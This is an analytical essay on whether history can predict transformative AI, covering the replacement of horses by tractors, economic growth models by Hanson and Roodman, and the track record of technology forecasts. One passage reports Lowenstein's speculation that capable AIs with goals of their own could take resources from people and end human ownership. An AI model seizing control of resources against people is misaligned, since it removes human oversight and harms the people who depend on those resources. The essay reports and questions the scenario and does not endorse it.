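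Engineers took decades to work out how to lay out a factory around separate electric motors, a problem that a sufficiently capable AI might have solved in an afternoon. But owners also waited because their old mills still ran, and AI would not have made those mills wear out any sooner. A bigger advantage could have persuaded owners to replace them anyway. A mill that was already paid for could compete with an electric factory that made cloth for a few percent less, but one that made cloth for a tenth of the cost would have put the mill out of business within a few years. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from history is strong if AI is somewhat better than what it replaces, and much weaker if it is ten times better.

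### Counting the horses

In December 2025 Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a short post called "Horses" that engines got about 20 percent better each decade for two centuries after 1700, but had little effect on horses for most of that time. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. Engines became equal to horses suddenly, even though they had improved steadily. He thinks the same may happen to people more quickly.

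The figure of 90 percent is wrong. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) keeps the results of the old farm censuses, which count horses and mules together. USDA puts the peak at more than 25 million in 1920, and USDA's *Horses and Mules* gives most of the later counts:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Average fall per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Just over 25 million | |
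| 1945 | 11.6 million | 3 percent |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 8 percent |
| 1954 | 4.1 million | 12 percent |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | 7 percent |

Even from the peak in 1920, the number fell by only about 70 percent by 1950. The usual figure for 1930 is about 19 million, which would make the fall over Jones's two decades about 60 percent. If the 7.6 million animals left in 1950 were a tenth of the 1930 number, there would have been 76 million in 1930, three times as many as at the peak. Horses in towns were too few to account for the difference. *Reshaping the Landscape* reports that in 1915 about 93 million acres of crops fed America's horses and mules, and 79 million of those acres fed work animals on farms.

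About 80 percent of American farms had a horse or a mule in 1930, and 54 percent still had one in 1950. The decline was fastest in the early 1950s, after the period Jones chose. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that by 1954 farmers had 4.69 million tractors, up from about 246,000 in 1920, and that tractors finally outnumbered horses and mules.

The corrected figures still support a good part of his argument. From the 1920s through the early 1940s, the number of animals fell by about 3 percent a year, then four times as fast. Horses may also have lost their work sooner than the counts suggest, because a farmer who bought a tractor could keep the old team until it died. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) analyzed the tractor as a replacement for worn-out equipment and concluded that the shift came far sooner than generally thought. They also found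 that farmers long kept both horses and tractors, mostly because early tractors could not do every job.

Engines increased the demand for horses for about a century before replacing them. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, the historian Matthew Lowenstein explains that railways took over long journeys but brought so many more passengers and so much more freight to the stations that people needed more horses for the last few miles. Anyone in 1900 who judged the prospects for horses by how engines had affected them so far would have been very hopeful.

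### The chess example

Jones's other historical example is chess. He wrote that computers have improved by about 50 Elo points a year since 1985. By his account, a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 percent ten years later.

These claims don't fit together. Elo ratings are numbers that predict results, and the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

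where *d* is how many points a player is ahead, and a draw counts as half a win. An expected score of 90 percent requires a lead of about 382 points, and 10 percent means being 382 points behind. To go from one to the other, the computer has to gain about 763 points. At 50 points a year that takes a little over 15 years. In ten years it would gain 500 points, and the grandmaster's expected score would drop from 90 percent to about 34.

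His starting date also looks wrong. The world champion had already lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and in 2000 a program called Junior scored half the possible points against grandmasters at a tournament in Dortmund.

The formula does support his general point, though. If the computer gains the same number of points every year, the odds in its favor grow by a constant factor, just as they did for electric motors. A gain of 50 points multiplies the odds by about 1.33. Suppose a grandmaster starts 1,000 points ahead and the computer gains 50 points a year. After ten years, his expected score has fallen only from 99.7 percent to about 95 percent, and he might reasonably think that nothing much is happening. Over the next ten years it falls to 50 percent, even though the computer improves no faster than before, and after another ten it is about 5 percent.

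Jones ends with an example from his own work. He and a few colleagues used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from new employees at Anthropic. Within six months of the company's AI becoming good enough to answer some of them, 80 percent of those questions had stopped coming to people. The replacement was very fast, but this is about the easiest case possible. The task was uniform, a wrong answer did little harm, and the users worked for the company that made the AI. Answering these questions was also only part of Jones's job.

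### Why a steady trend can bring a sudden change

How quickly a machine replaces horses depends on how fast it improves and how much the quality required varies between uses. Suppose a farmer on flat, open land will switch from horses to an engine as soon as engines reach a certain quality, while a farmer on steep, stony land needs an engine twice as good. If engines improve 20 percent per decade, the second farmer switches about 38 years after the first. If engines double in quality every year, he switches one year later.

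Suppose the hardest use needs a machine ten times as good as the easiest. The whole changeover takes about 126 years if the machine improves by 20 percent per decade, and a little over three years if it doubles in quality every year. The machine improves smoothly in all these cases, but someone who saw only the farms would call some of the changes gradual and others abrupt.

Most of the disagreement over AI is about how much its uses differ and how fast it will improve. Narayanan and Kapoor think that uses differ enormously, since writing a birthday poem requires far less reliability than running a hospital ward, and that each industry will need its own products, rules and habits. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will improve so fast that even enormous differences between uses won't delay it for long. Jones's post shows that steady progress can end in sudden replacement, but not how much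 human jobs differ, so it adds little to either side. Chess games are all alike, and horses did only a handful of jobs, though replacing them on American farms still took around forty years.

The sum leaves out prices. A farmer compares what a tractor costs with what it saves, so he may not buy a better one that costs twice as much. The same reasoning still applies if "better" means more work done per dollar.

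### Whether people could always find other work

Ten months before Jones's post, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok explained in *What About The Horses?* (2025) why he thought human labor would not lose its value as horses' labor had. He wrote it because readers kept asking him about horses after an earlier article in which he argued that AGI would not make human labor worthless.

His earlier argument relied on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or check 10 translations, and a person can write one report or check one translation. The AI gives up 10 reports for each translation it checks, and the person gives up only one. So it makes sense for the AI to write reports and the person to check translations.

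But this guarantees only that the person will have something useful to do, not what it will pay. If an hour of AI costs 10 cents, the AI can check a translation for one cent. Nobody will pay a person more than that, so the person would earn a cent an hour. If chips were so scarce that an hour of AI cost 1,000 dollars, the same person could charge up to 100 dollars. Matthew Barnett and Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection in general terms. They granted that human work would keep some value, just as horses could still pull carts in 1950, but said it might be worth less than it costs to keep a person alive.

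Barnett had a simple model of how wages could fall that far. In it, AI workers are perfect substitutes for human ones, so that building a billion of them is like adding a billion people to the labor force. In a common version of this model,

wage = *A* × (*K* / *L*)^(1/3),

up to a constant, where *A* stands for the level of technology, *K* for capital such as buildings and machines, and *L* for labor of both kinds. If *L* grows eightfold and nothing else changes, wages halve. They recover if capital also grows eightfold or if *A* doubles, but that may take a long time.

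Tabarrok gives three reasons to expect better. He first argues that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute would be better than us by the same factor at everything, and he says engines were about 100 times better than horses at all of their tasks. An AI that can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists would not meet that standard, and the more such AIs there are, the more an extra human economist can add. He notes that even workers with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other.

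That is the weakest part of his case, because it isn't what happened on farms. Farmers kept both horses and tractors for decades because horses had a comparative advantage in jobs that early tractors did badly. Then engineers built tractors that could do those jobs too. Likewise, AI is now much better at some human tasks than at others, but that doesn't show that the gap will last. Tabarrok partly allows for this. His list of what would prove him wrong includes fairly expensive robots of roughly human intelligence that replace many workers without adding much to technology or income.

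His next reason, a better one, is that new technology makes people more productive because they can use it, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. Food has become far cheaper, but farmers still earn a living because each one produces so much more of it. This reason extends to machines that run themselves only if people still add something to them. An AI makes a human manager more productive if it needs one, but not if it works better alone.

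Finally, he argues that people will own the AIs and will spend the income on things that other people make. Rich societies already spend a lot on restaurants, health care and handmade goods. Horses owned nothing, and the people who grew richer from tractors did not spend the money on more horse rides. This seems the biggest difference between the two cases. But ownership protects only the owners, and a translator with no shares in an AI company would depend on shareholders wanting to hire her.

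Lowenstein doubts that ownership would last if AI became far more capable than people and had goals of its own. He stresses how much land it took to feed horses. According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, from 1880 to 1920 farm horses and mules ate the produce of about 22 percent of the cropland that American farmers harvested, and animals in cities and mines ate the produce of another 5 percent. People bore horses no ill will, and many were fond of them, but they were not willing to keep giving them a quarter of the harvest. Lowenstein thinks that AIs with no ill will toward people could likewise decide that people use too much land and energy, and that trade would not protect us. This goes well beyond Jones's point about jobs. It also depends on AIs controlling resources in their own right, and the history of tractors is not evidence for or against that.

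### Trends, dates and numbers

People foresaw that electricity and engines would change a great deal. David notes that by 1900 farsighted engineers expected electricity to transform factories, shops and homes, when hardly any home had it. Lowenstein describes people early in the Industrial Revolution who warned that machines would make horses obsolete. They were right that horses would be replaced, but some expected canals or railways to replace them, and others later feared the bicycle would.

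The dates were much harder to predict. The 1920s boom in factory productivity depended partly on how American states regulated electric companies, on a war in Europe and on immigration laws, none of which an engineer in 1900 could have worked out from the properties of a motor. In 1900, engines were getting better every year but the number of horses was still going up, so anyone trying to predict when engines would replace horses had to choose which trend to follow.

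Even after the decline had begun, its size was hard to judge. A forecaster in 1945 who expected horses and mules to keep falling by 3 percent a year would have predicted about 7.4 million for 1959, two and a half times the real number. Someone who in 1954 expected the 12 percent a year of the early 1950s to continue would have predicted almost none by the end of the century. Instead the number rose again. According to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, the farm census of 2002 counted 3.7 million horses and related animals, which was 19 percent more than five years earlier, and it left out many that lived in places too small to count as farms. (The census had also widened its definition of a farm in 1987, so the figure is not strictly comparable with those of the 1950s.)

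Narayanan and Kapoor limit how far ahead they look for a similar reason. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about preparing for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They say they don't know what will follow the world of advanced AI they describe. But they still predict timing when they claim that AI will need decades to get that far, and the histories of motors and horses are a much better guide to the direction of such a change than to its timing.

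## Whether long-run growth predicts another jump

In 1900 nobody could have listed the inventions of the coming century, but someone might have predicted how much they would add to world output. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried this in retrospect by fitting a model to estimates of world output up to 1900 and using it to predict growth over the next hundred years. The model gave a 35-fold increase, and the actual increase was 37-fold.

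If such forecasts are reliable, inventions can be unpredictable individually and still have a predictable total effect. An insurer can't say which customers will die this year, but it knows roughly how many will. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that most improvements are small ones that builders and users make, and that even a spectacular improvement to one part of a large system usually helps the whole only a little. The world economy has more parts than anything else people have made, so its growth should be the smoothest.

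The test is less impressive than it looks because Hanson chose the model after seeing how the twentieth century went, and another model, which he preferred, predicted only a 22-fold increase. Averaging also can't smooth out an invention that changes nearly every part of the economy, as farming did. We can learn about transformative AI from growth figures only by finding a pattern in those rare changes.

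### Hanson's three growth modes

Hanson looked for one in 54 estimates of world output, which go back two million years. He found that they fit three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant rate:

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
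| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

The world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. In Hanson's model, the farming mode gives way slowly to industry, which overtakes it only around 2020, so for now the mixture of the two doubles about every 15 years.

Hanson predicts the next mode by assuming that the next speed-up will be about as large as the earlier ones. (He also counts a mode before hunting, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years.) On that assumption, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At two weeks per doubling, output would grow about 67 million-fold in a year.

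That range depends on how one models the change from farming to industry. Hanson also tried adding several exponential curves together, which required an extra growth mode between farming and industry that doubled every 58 years. This version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but it allows the next doubling time to be anything from under three weeks to four years. An economy that doubled every four years would grow by about 19 percent a year, which would be extraordinary but far less than 67 million-fold.

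Hanson's 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum contains an arithmetic error. Using rounder figures than before, he took past speed-ups of 60 and 250 times and a present doubling time of 15 years, and concluded that the next economy would double in "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks. His published range fits his older doubling time of 6.3 years. In the abstract of a later version of the original paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

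He estimates the date by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. By his count in 2008, output had doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times under industry, so the next mode seemed overdue. Brains had doubled 16 times, and if industry also lasts for 16 doublings, the change will come around 2075. Other ways of counting in the original paper gave dates from 1963 to 2162.

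To try the same method on the industrial revolution, suppose an economist in 1700 had known the first two rows of the table. If he had expected the next speed-up to match the last one, he would have predicted an economy that doubled every 3.7 years, about four times as fast as ours. If he had expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting, he would have put the change around the year 3200, more than a thousand years late. Hanson tested these models on data up to 1900 and also came to think that they predict growth rates better than dates.

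Hanson suggests that a new growth mode might be visible in a small part of the economy before it affects the whole. Scientific journals have doubled in number about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. An observer who noticed this in 1780 had a clue to how fast the future economy would grow. But Hanson adds that fast-growing activities almost always slow down when they reach the limits of the surrounding economy. The observer would have needed a reason to think science was an exception, and the same goes for anyone who now points to computer hardware, which for decades doubled every year or two.

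Hanson's forecast of a jump in growth did not depend on knowing which invention would cause it. He reasoned that the invention would have to relieve the shortage of human time and attention, since about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. In 2008 he thought the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century was to scan a human brain and copy it in software. AI companies have since made great progress by training neural networks on data instead. His forecast of the effect on growth may still be right even if he was wrong about the kind of invention.

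### A curve that reaches infinity

Other researchers fit a single accelerating curve in place of separate modes. The equation is

dY/dt = *a*Y^(1+*b*),

where Y is output and dY/dt is how much it increases per year. Dividing by Y gives the percentage growth rate, *a*Y^*b*. If *b* is zero, the economy always grows at the rate *a*. If *b* is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, which is hyperbolic growth.

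With *a* = 0.01, *b* = 1 and a starting output of 1, the solution is Y = 1 / (1 − 0.01*t*), where *t* is the number of years. Growth begins at 1 percent a year, and output takes 50 years to double. By then the economy is growing at 2 percent, so the next doubling takes 25 years, the one after that 12.5, and so on. All the doublings, however many there are, fit into 100 years.

| Year | Output with steady 1 percent growth | Output with hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth rate |
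|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 percent |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 | 2 percent |
| 75 | 2.1 | 4 | 4 percent |
| 90 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 percent |
| 99 | 2.7 | 100 | 100 percent |
| 100 | 2.7 | Infinite | Infinite |

After 50 years, halfway to the date when one economy's output becomes infinite, the two economies still look fairly similar. Someone with rough figures for those years could easily mistake one for the other.

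Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a more elaborate version of this equation to world output since 10,000 BCE. He estimated *b* at 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. He also added random shocks, so the model produces many possible histories, some with early breakthroughs and some with long setbacks.

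Roodman hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. But when he started the model from the real output of 2019, the chance of avoiding infinite output was 1 in 10^69. The median date for reaching it was 2047, give or take 16 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by a colleague of his, translates this into the less absurd forecast that the world economy has an even chance of growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

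Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, which would break the laws of physics. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his account for general readers, he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulation produced a crash instead of an explosion.

The model has a plausible theory behind it. Only one farmer can use a plow at a time, but any number can use the idea of a plow. A larger economy can spend more on looking for ideas, and each idea then benefits more people. In Roodman's example, workers, machines and skills all double in a generation, which doubles output. If technology doubles too, output quadruples. The next generation then has four times as much to invest, and its output grows ninefold. Growth doesn't accelerate this way in standard models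 because technology is assumed to improve at a fixed rate, however rich a society becomes.

### The industrial revolution surprised the model

Roodman tested whether his model could have predicted the industrial revolution. He fitted it to the figures up to 1700 and ran it forward many times to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated results. When he added the 1820 figure and predicted 1870, actual output was again surprisingly high, and the same happened for 1913. Since 1990, the model has instead predicted faster growth than the world has had.

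The curve fits the industrial revolution well only if the later figures are already known. It also does badly with other measures of progress. When Roodman fitted the model to income per person, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BCE.

Recent growth has also been slower than a simple hyperbolic curve predicts. On such a curve, without random shocks, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of *b* and the number of years left before infinity. With Roodman's *b* and 28 years left in 2019, the world economy should already have been growing by more than 6 percent a year. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of about 3.7 percent a year.

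The date at which the fitted curves reach infinity has also tended to move. According to Fisher and Severini, the American historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal production in 1904 and later extended his law of acceleration to human thought. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population. Hanson fitted one to world output, and it fitted much worse than his growth modes did. Roodman also tried his model on data that ended in 2000, including a set by the economic historian Bradford De Long.

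| Who fitted the curve | What it describes | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Technological progress | By 2025 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population | November 13, 2026 |
| Hanson | World output | 2004 |
| Roodman, De Long's data to 2000 | World output | 2022 |
| Roodman, his own data to 2000 | World output | 2031 |
| Roodman, his own data to 2019 | World output | 2047 |

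Von Foerster was evidently joking about the exact day, which is a Friday the 13th. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Adding 19 years of data made Roodman's projected explosion 16 years later. If growth stays as it has been, the next fit will probably give a later date again.

### Kurzweil's curve and Modis's

Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in the mid-2040s also relies on a long-run pattern. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one with a steeper S-curve takes over each time, so overall progress keeps growing exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and traces it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

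Past S-curves are not evidence that a new one will start on time. Engineers have kept finding ways to improve computer chips for decades, but passenger jets have flown at much the same speed since the 1960s. If a new S-curve did reliably follow the old one, that would answer the horse argument, since one could know that something would replace the current technology without knowing what.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that the long-run trend is an S-curve too, because every natural growth process that looks exponential turns out to be one. In a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been reached. A quantity at 1 percent of its limit still grows at 99 percent of its original rate, and at 10 percent of its limit it grows at 90 percent. So by the time anyone can see the slowdown, only about a tenfold increase remains, which is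 roughly what Modis expects for Kurzweil's trend.

He also points out that if the exponential pattern had continued, 2025 would have had more milestones than the entire twentieth century, and Modis thought such events were already overdue when he wrote. By any ordinary definition of a milestone, 2025 did not come close. That counts against this particular curve, but a list of milestones is a poor measure of progress, because somebody has to decide which events belong on it and recent ones are easier to remember. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis of the milestones that both men used, treats them as following a hyperbolic curve. People have now fitted an exponential, an S-curve and a hyperbola to much the same list.

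Modis's weak point is estimating how high the limit is. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), he wrote that the share of people online was leveling off everywhere, at 68 percent in the United States, 45 percent in Europe and 8 percent in the rest of the world. He concluded that the boom years were over, but the American share later passed 90 percent. He did worse with poorer countries, where he expected no significant growth for a couple of decades, yet by 2015 about a third of people in developing countries were online.

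Internet use in rich countries followed an S-curve, so Modis was right about the shape. But an S-curve with a limit of 70 percent looks almost the same as one with a limit of 90 percent until use nears 70 percent. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) gives world population and oil production as examples of explosive growth that slowed sharply before reaching a predicted ceiling, but both have risen a good deal since. Modis is surely right that nothing physical grows exponentially forever, but we can't infer from that whether technology will level off next year or after another thousandfold increase.

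### How good the ancient figures are

Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying 4 million people by 400 dollars, a common estimate of what one person needs to survive for a year. Population estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement makes them look more reliable than they are, because researchers have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures. Roodman used a set whose compilers acknowledged, half in jest, that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

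Some of the figures also depend on Roodman's assumptions. For dates before 1500, he often filled in income per person by assuming it rose and fell with population. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death reduced the population, but in his series world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400.

Roodman tested how much such errors matter by dividing the oldest figures by about 2.7 and later, better-known ones by less. In a second test, he multiplied each original figure by the factor he had divided it by in the first. The median date of the explosion moved only to 2050 in the first test and 2043 in the second, which suggests that errors in the general level of the figures matter little. But both tests move neighboring figures in the same direction, so they can't show whether growth before 1700 gradually sped up, as Roodman's curve requires, or held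 steady, as in Hanson's farming mode.

There is even less evidence about hunter-gatherers, because Hanson's figures for the time before 10,000 BCE come from two population estimates. One is about 10,000 people two million years ago, which geneticists inferred from modern DNA. Roodman notes that this counts only the population we descend from, and others may have been alive. The other estimate is half a million people about 750,000 years ago. Roodman found that the area and density given in the source imply 9.65 million, and its author readily assumed there was a mistake when Roodman wrote to ask about it.

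Hanson's doubling time may still be roughly right. The older estimates that Roodman prefers, which start with 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, imply a doubling about every 200,000 years. But Roodman doesn't claim that they are reliable, and adding them to his own model lowers the chance of an eventual explosion, calculated from the start of the data, from near certainty to about 2 percent.

### Steady growth and harder ideas

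Modern figures are far better, and they show little acceleration. In a post on Second Thoughts, Steve Newman uses a graph of world output to argue that the coming decades are a likely time for AI to transform everything. A reader replied that on a logarithmic scale, where a constant growth rate makes a straight line, the graph has been straight since 1950. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820.

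This counts against Roodman's curve much more than against Hanson's modes. Hanson cites the steady growth from 1950 to 2003, since he expects growth to be steady within a mode and to change only between modes. The objection doesn't refute his view because he predicts nothing unusual until the jump begins, but for the same reason decades of steady growth can't confirm it.

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists gave a reason to expect growth to slow. They found in 2020 that the same research effort produces less and less progress. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, companies needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If that trend continues, the number of researchers has to keep growing just to maintain the present rate of progress, but the world's population will not keep growing at its old pace.

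Roodman replies that growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, if the economy puts enough extra resources into looking for them. His colleague's post explains why this may have happened in the past but not recently. For most of history, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. That loop could speed up growth even if each new idea took more work than the last. People eventually responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, which broke the loop. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also thinks this theory can account for both ancient acceleration and 150 years of constant growth in the richest countries.

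AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers, because a richer economy could build more AI researchers even if it did not raise more human ones. This is a better argument than extending a curve because it explains both the acceleration and the pause. But the forecast then depends on whether AI can do the work of human researchers, which we can't learn from output figures from the Middle Ages.

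The newest challenge goes further and disputes the premise that productivity, meaning how much an economy gets out of a given amount of labor and capital, normally grows by a constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares that account with one in which productivity rises by a constant amount each year, and finds strong evidence for the constant amount across countries and periods. In the equation above, this is the case where *b* is −1. An economy that starts at 1 and adds 0.01 a year reaches only 2 after a century, and its percentage growth rate falls by half.

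Additive growth would count against Roodman's curve, although world output also depends on the number of people and machines, which can multiply. It is compatible with Hanson's jumps, since Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that the yearly additions got larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. That could happen again, but the theory as Philippon states it doesn't predict when.

### Which forecasts the figures support

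Growth figures don't show which invention will come next, but they do refute the claim that growth could never become many times faster. It has done so at least once, with industry, and probably also with farming. An economist who assumes that the world will grow by 2 or 3 percent a year for centuries is therefore making a bolder forecast than it seems. But anyone who predicts how much faster growth will become has only two past jumps to extrapolate from, and the estimates from Hanson's two models of those jumps differ by a factor of about a hundred.

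The estimated probability of a jump this century depends on whether one measures past time in years or in doublings of output. There have been about two jumps in the last 10,000 years, or one every 5,000 years, which suggests a chance of about 2 percent per century. By Hanson's 2008 count, there have been two jumps in 26 doublings, or one every 13 doublings. If the world economy doubles five more times in the next hundred years, that rate suggests a chance of about one in three.

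Hanson's reason for counting doublings is that a larger economy gives people more chances to discover how to grow faster. That is plausible, but it also means people have had more chances since 1950 than in any earlier period of the same length, and they have not yet found a faster way to grow that shows in the growth figures.

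## How well past forecasts of technology have done

The horse argument assumes that people usually fail to foresee the next technology. Nobody can test this for prehistoric hunters, but people have published thousands of technology forecasts since the late nineteenth century, and several researchers have checked which came true. The hit rates they found range from 3 percent to 100 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they chose and scored the forecasts.

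### Three famous mistakes

People who think that even inventors can't see a few years ahead often cite stories about Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi, all of which need some correction.

In a speech in France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. The remark comes from later recollections, which vary, and a biography that Orville authorized gives a thousand years instead of fifty. Wilbur also told his audience that he had avoided predictions ever since because of the mistake. But ten months earlier, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to a fellow pioneer of flight, he had defended his prediction that nobody else would solve the problem independently for at least five years. He enjoyed pointing out that three rivals had expected somebody in France to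 surpass the Wrights within three months, and that two years had since passed. Twelve days after he wrote the letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometer circuit near Paris. Whether this proved Wilbur wrong depends on what counts as solving the problem, because Farman's machine had no proper means of banking.

Newspapers made Rutherford's mistake look worse than it was. He spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in England in September 1933. *Marsh of Science* (1933), a short press cable in New Zealand's Evening Star, reported him as saying that experiments had proved that hopes of releasing the atom's energy were "moonshine". A fuller version of the quotation limits the claim to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* also gives his reasoning, which was that speeding up the protons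 that bombarded the atoms took more energy than the atoms released when they broke.

Rutherford was right about that method, but he had not thought of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others, so nobody has to keep supplying fast particles. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of it that autumn while walking around London, thinking about Rutherford's remark. H. G. Wells had already described atomic power and atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, which Szilard had read.

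Fermi's 1939 forecast about a chain reaction in uranium may not have been a mistake. Szilard recalled that Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, put it at 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if we may die of it. People now retell this as Fermi being 90 percent sure that a chain reaction was impossible, less than four years before he ran the first one himself. But a single case cannot show that his estimate was bad, because events that a good forecaster gives a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten.

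Even three clear mistakes would be little evidence of how often people are wrong. If people made 10,000 forecasts and 95 percent came true, there would still be 500 failures to quote. These stories also became famous because the invention arrived soon after somebody doubted it, while hardly anybody quotes the pessimists who were right about fusion. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades, and even a forecast of fifty years would have been too optimistic.

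In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most arguments about long-range forecasting are purely anecdotal. Optimists list a few predictions that look prescient, and skeptics list a few that failed badly.

### Scoring whole lists

A fairer method is to score every item on a list written before the outcomes were known. The best-known such list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had founded the Hudson Institute, a research organization. The book names 100 technical innovations that he and Wiener considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century.

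Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked how many past technology forecasts had come true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that eight experts with scientific and industrial backgrounds each scored every forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, a 4 a wrong prediction, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard.

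The forecasts rated most accurate were of cheap worldwide communication, perhaps by satellite or "light pipes", and of the widespread use of computers in business. Among the worst were forecasts that people would hibernate for months and that nuclear explosives would be used for mining. Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, so fewer than 45 percent of the others on the list must have been. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist Kay (1998) found that the same institute's forecasts had expected too much of nearly everything except electronics.

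The figure of 45 percent does not distinguish forecasts that named the wrong invention from those that got the date wrong. Albright's panel would have given a 3 to a forecast that named the right invention but came true in 2005, and that forecast would have counted as a failure, just as the forecast of human hibernation did.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list, an ambiguous statement. Muehlhauser inferred what they meant from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favor correspond to a probability of 83 percent, so they must have given the 100 "very likely" innovations a higher probability than that. Ordinary people do better. When they say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a hard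 general-knowledge question, they are right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, later took up a challenge from Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future and warned against choosing only those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people read them for their stories, but he told Arb to score only their nonfiction.

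In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files, covering roughly a third of the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and extracted every prediction it could find. Most were for at least thirty years ahead. Asimov got about half of his right, Clarke did about as well, and Heinlein got about 35 percent right. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the writers were neither great nor terrible.

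Arb also graded how hard each prediction had been, from things people already knew to things no trend pointed to. Karnofsky thought Asimov came out best on this measure too. In 1964, for instance, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their telephone screens. Several of Heinlein's successes were much easier, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

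Karnofsky thought the three writers had been guessing casually, whereas people who now forecast transformative AI survey experts and weigh competing arguments. He argued that even if the AI forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, being right 50 percent of the time on hard questions is enough to take them seriously. He had a stake in this conclusion, because he had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history.

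Karnofsky's reading of the record seems fair, but his inference from Asimov's forecasts to forecasts about AI is weak. Asimov's successes were mostly single devices, and as one of Karnofsky's readers objected, an AI that outdoes humanity at science would be a far bigger change than anything on these lists. If a writer is right about half the devices he predicts, it doesn't follow that each of his other claims has a 50 percent chance of being right.

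The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people whose records he already knew, and found every one he checked had done badly. He scored Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10 percent. Others, like Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score. Luu then added some people he remembered as good forecasters, including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got 50 percent.

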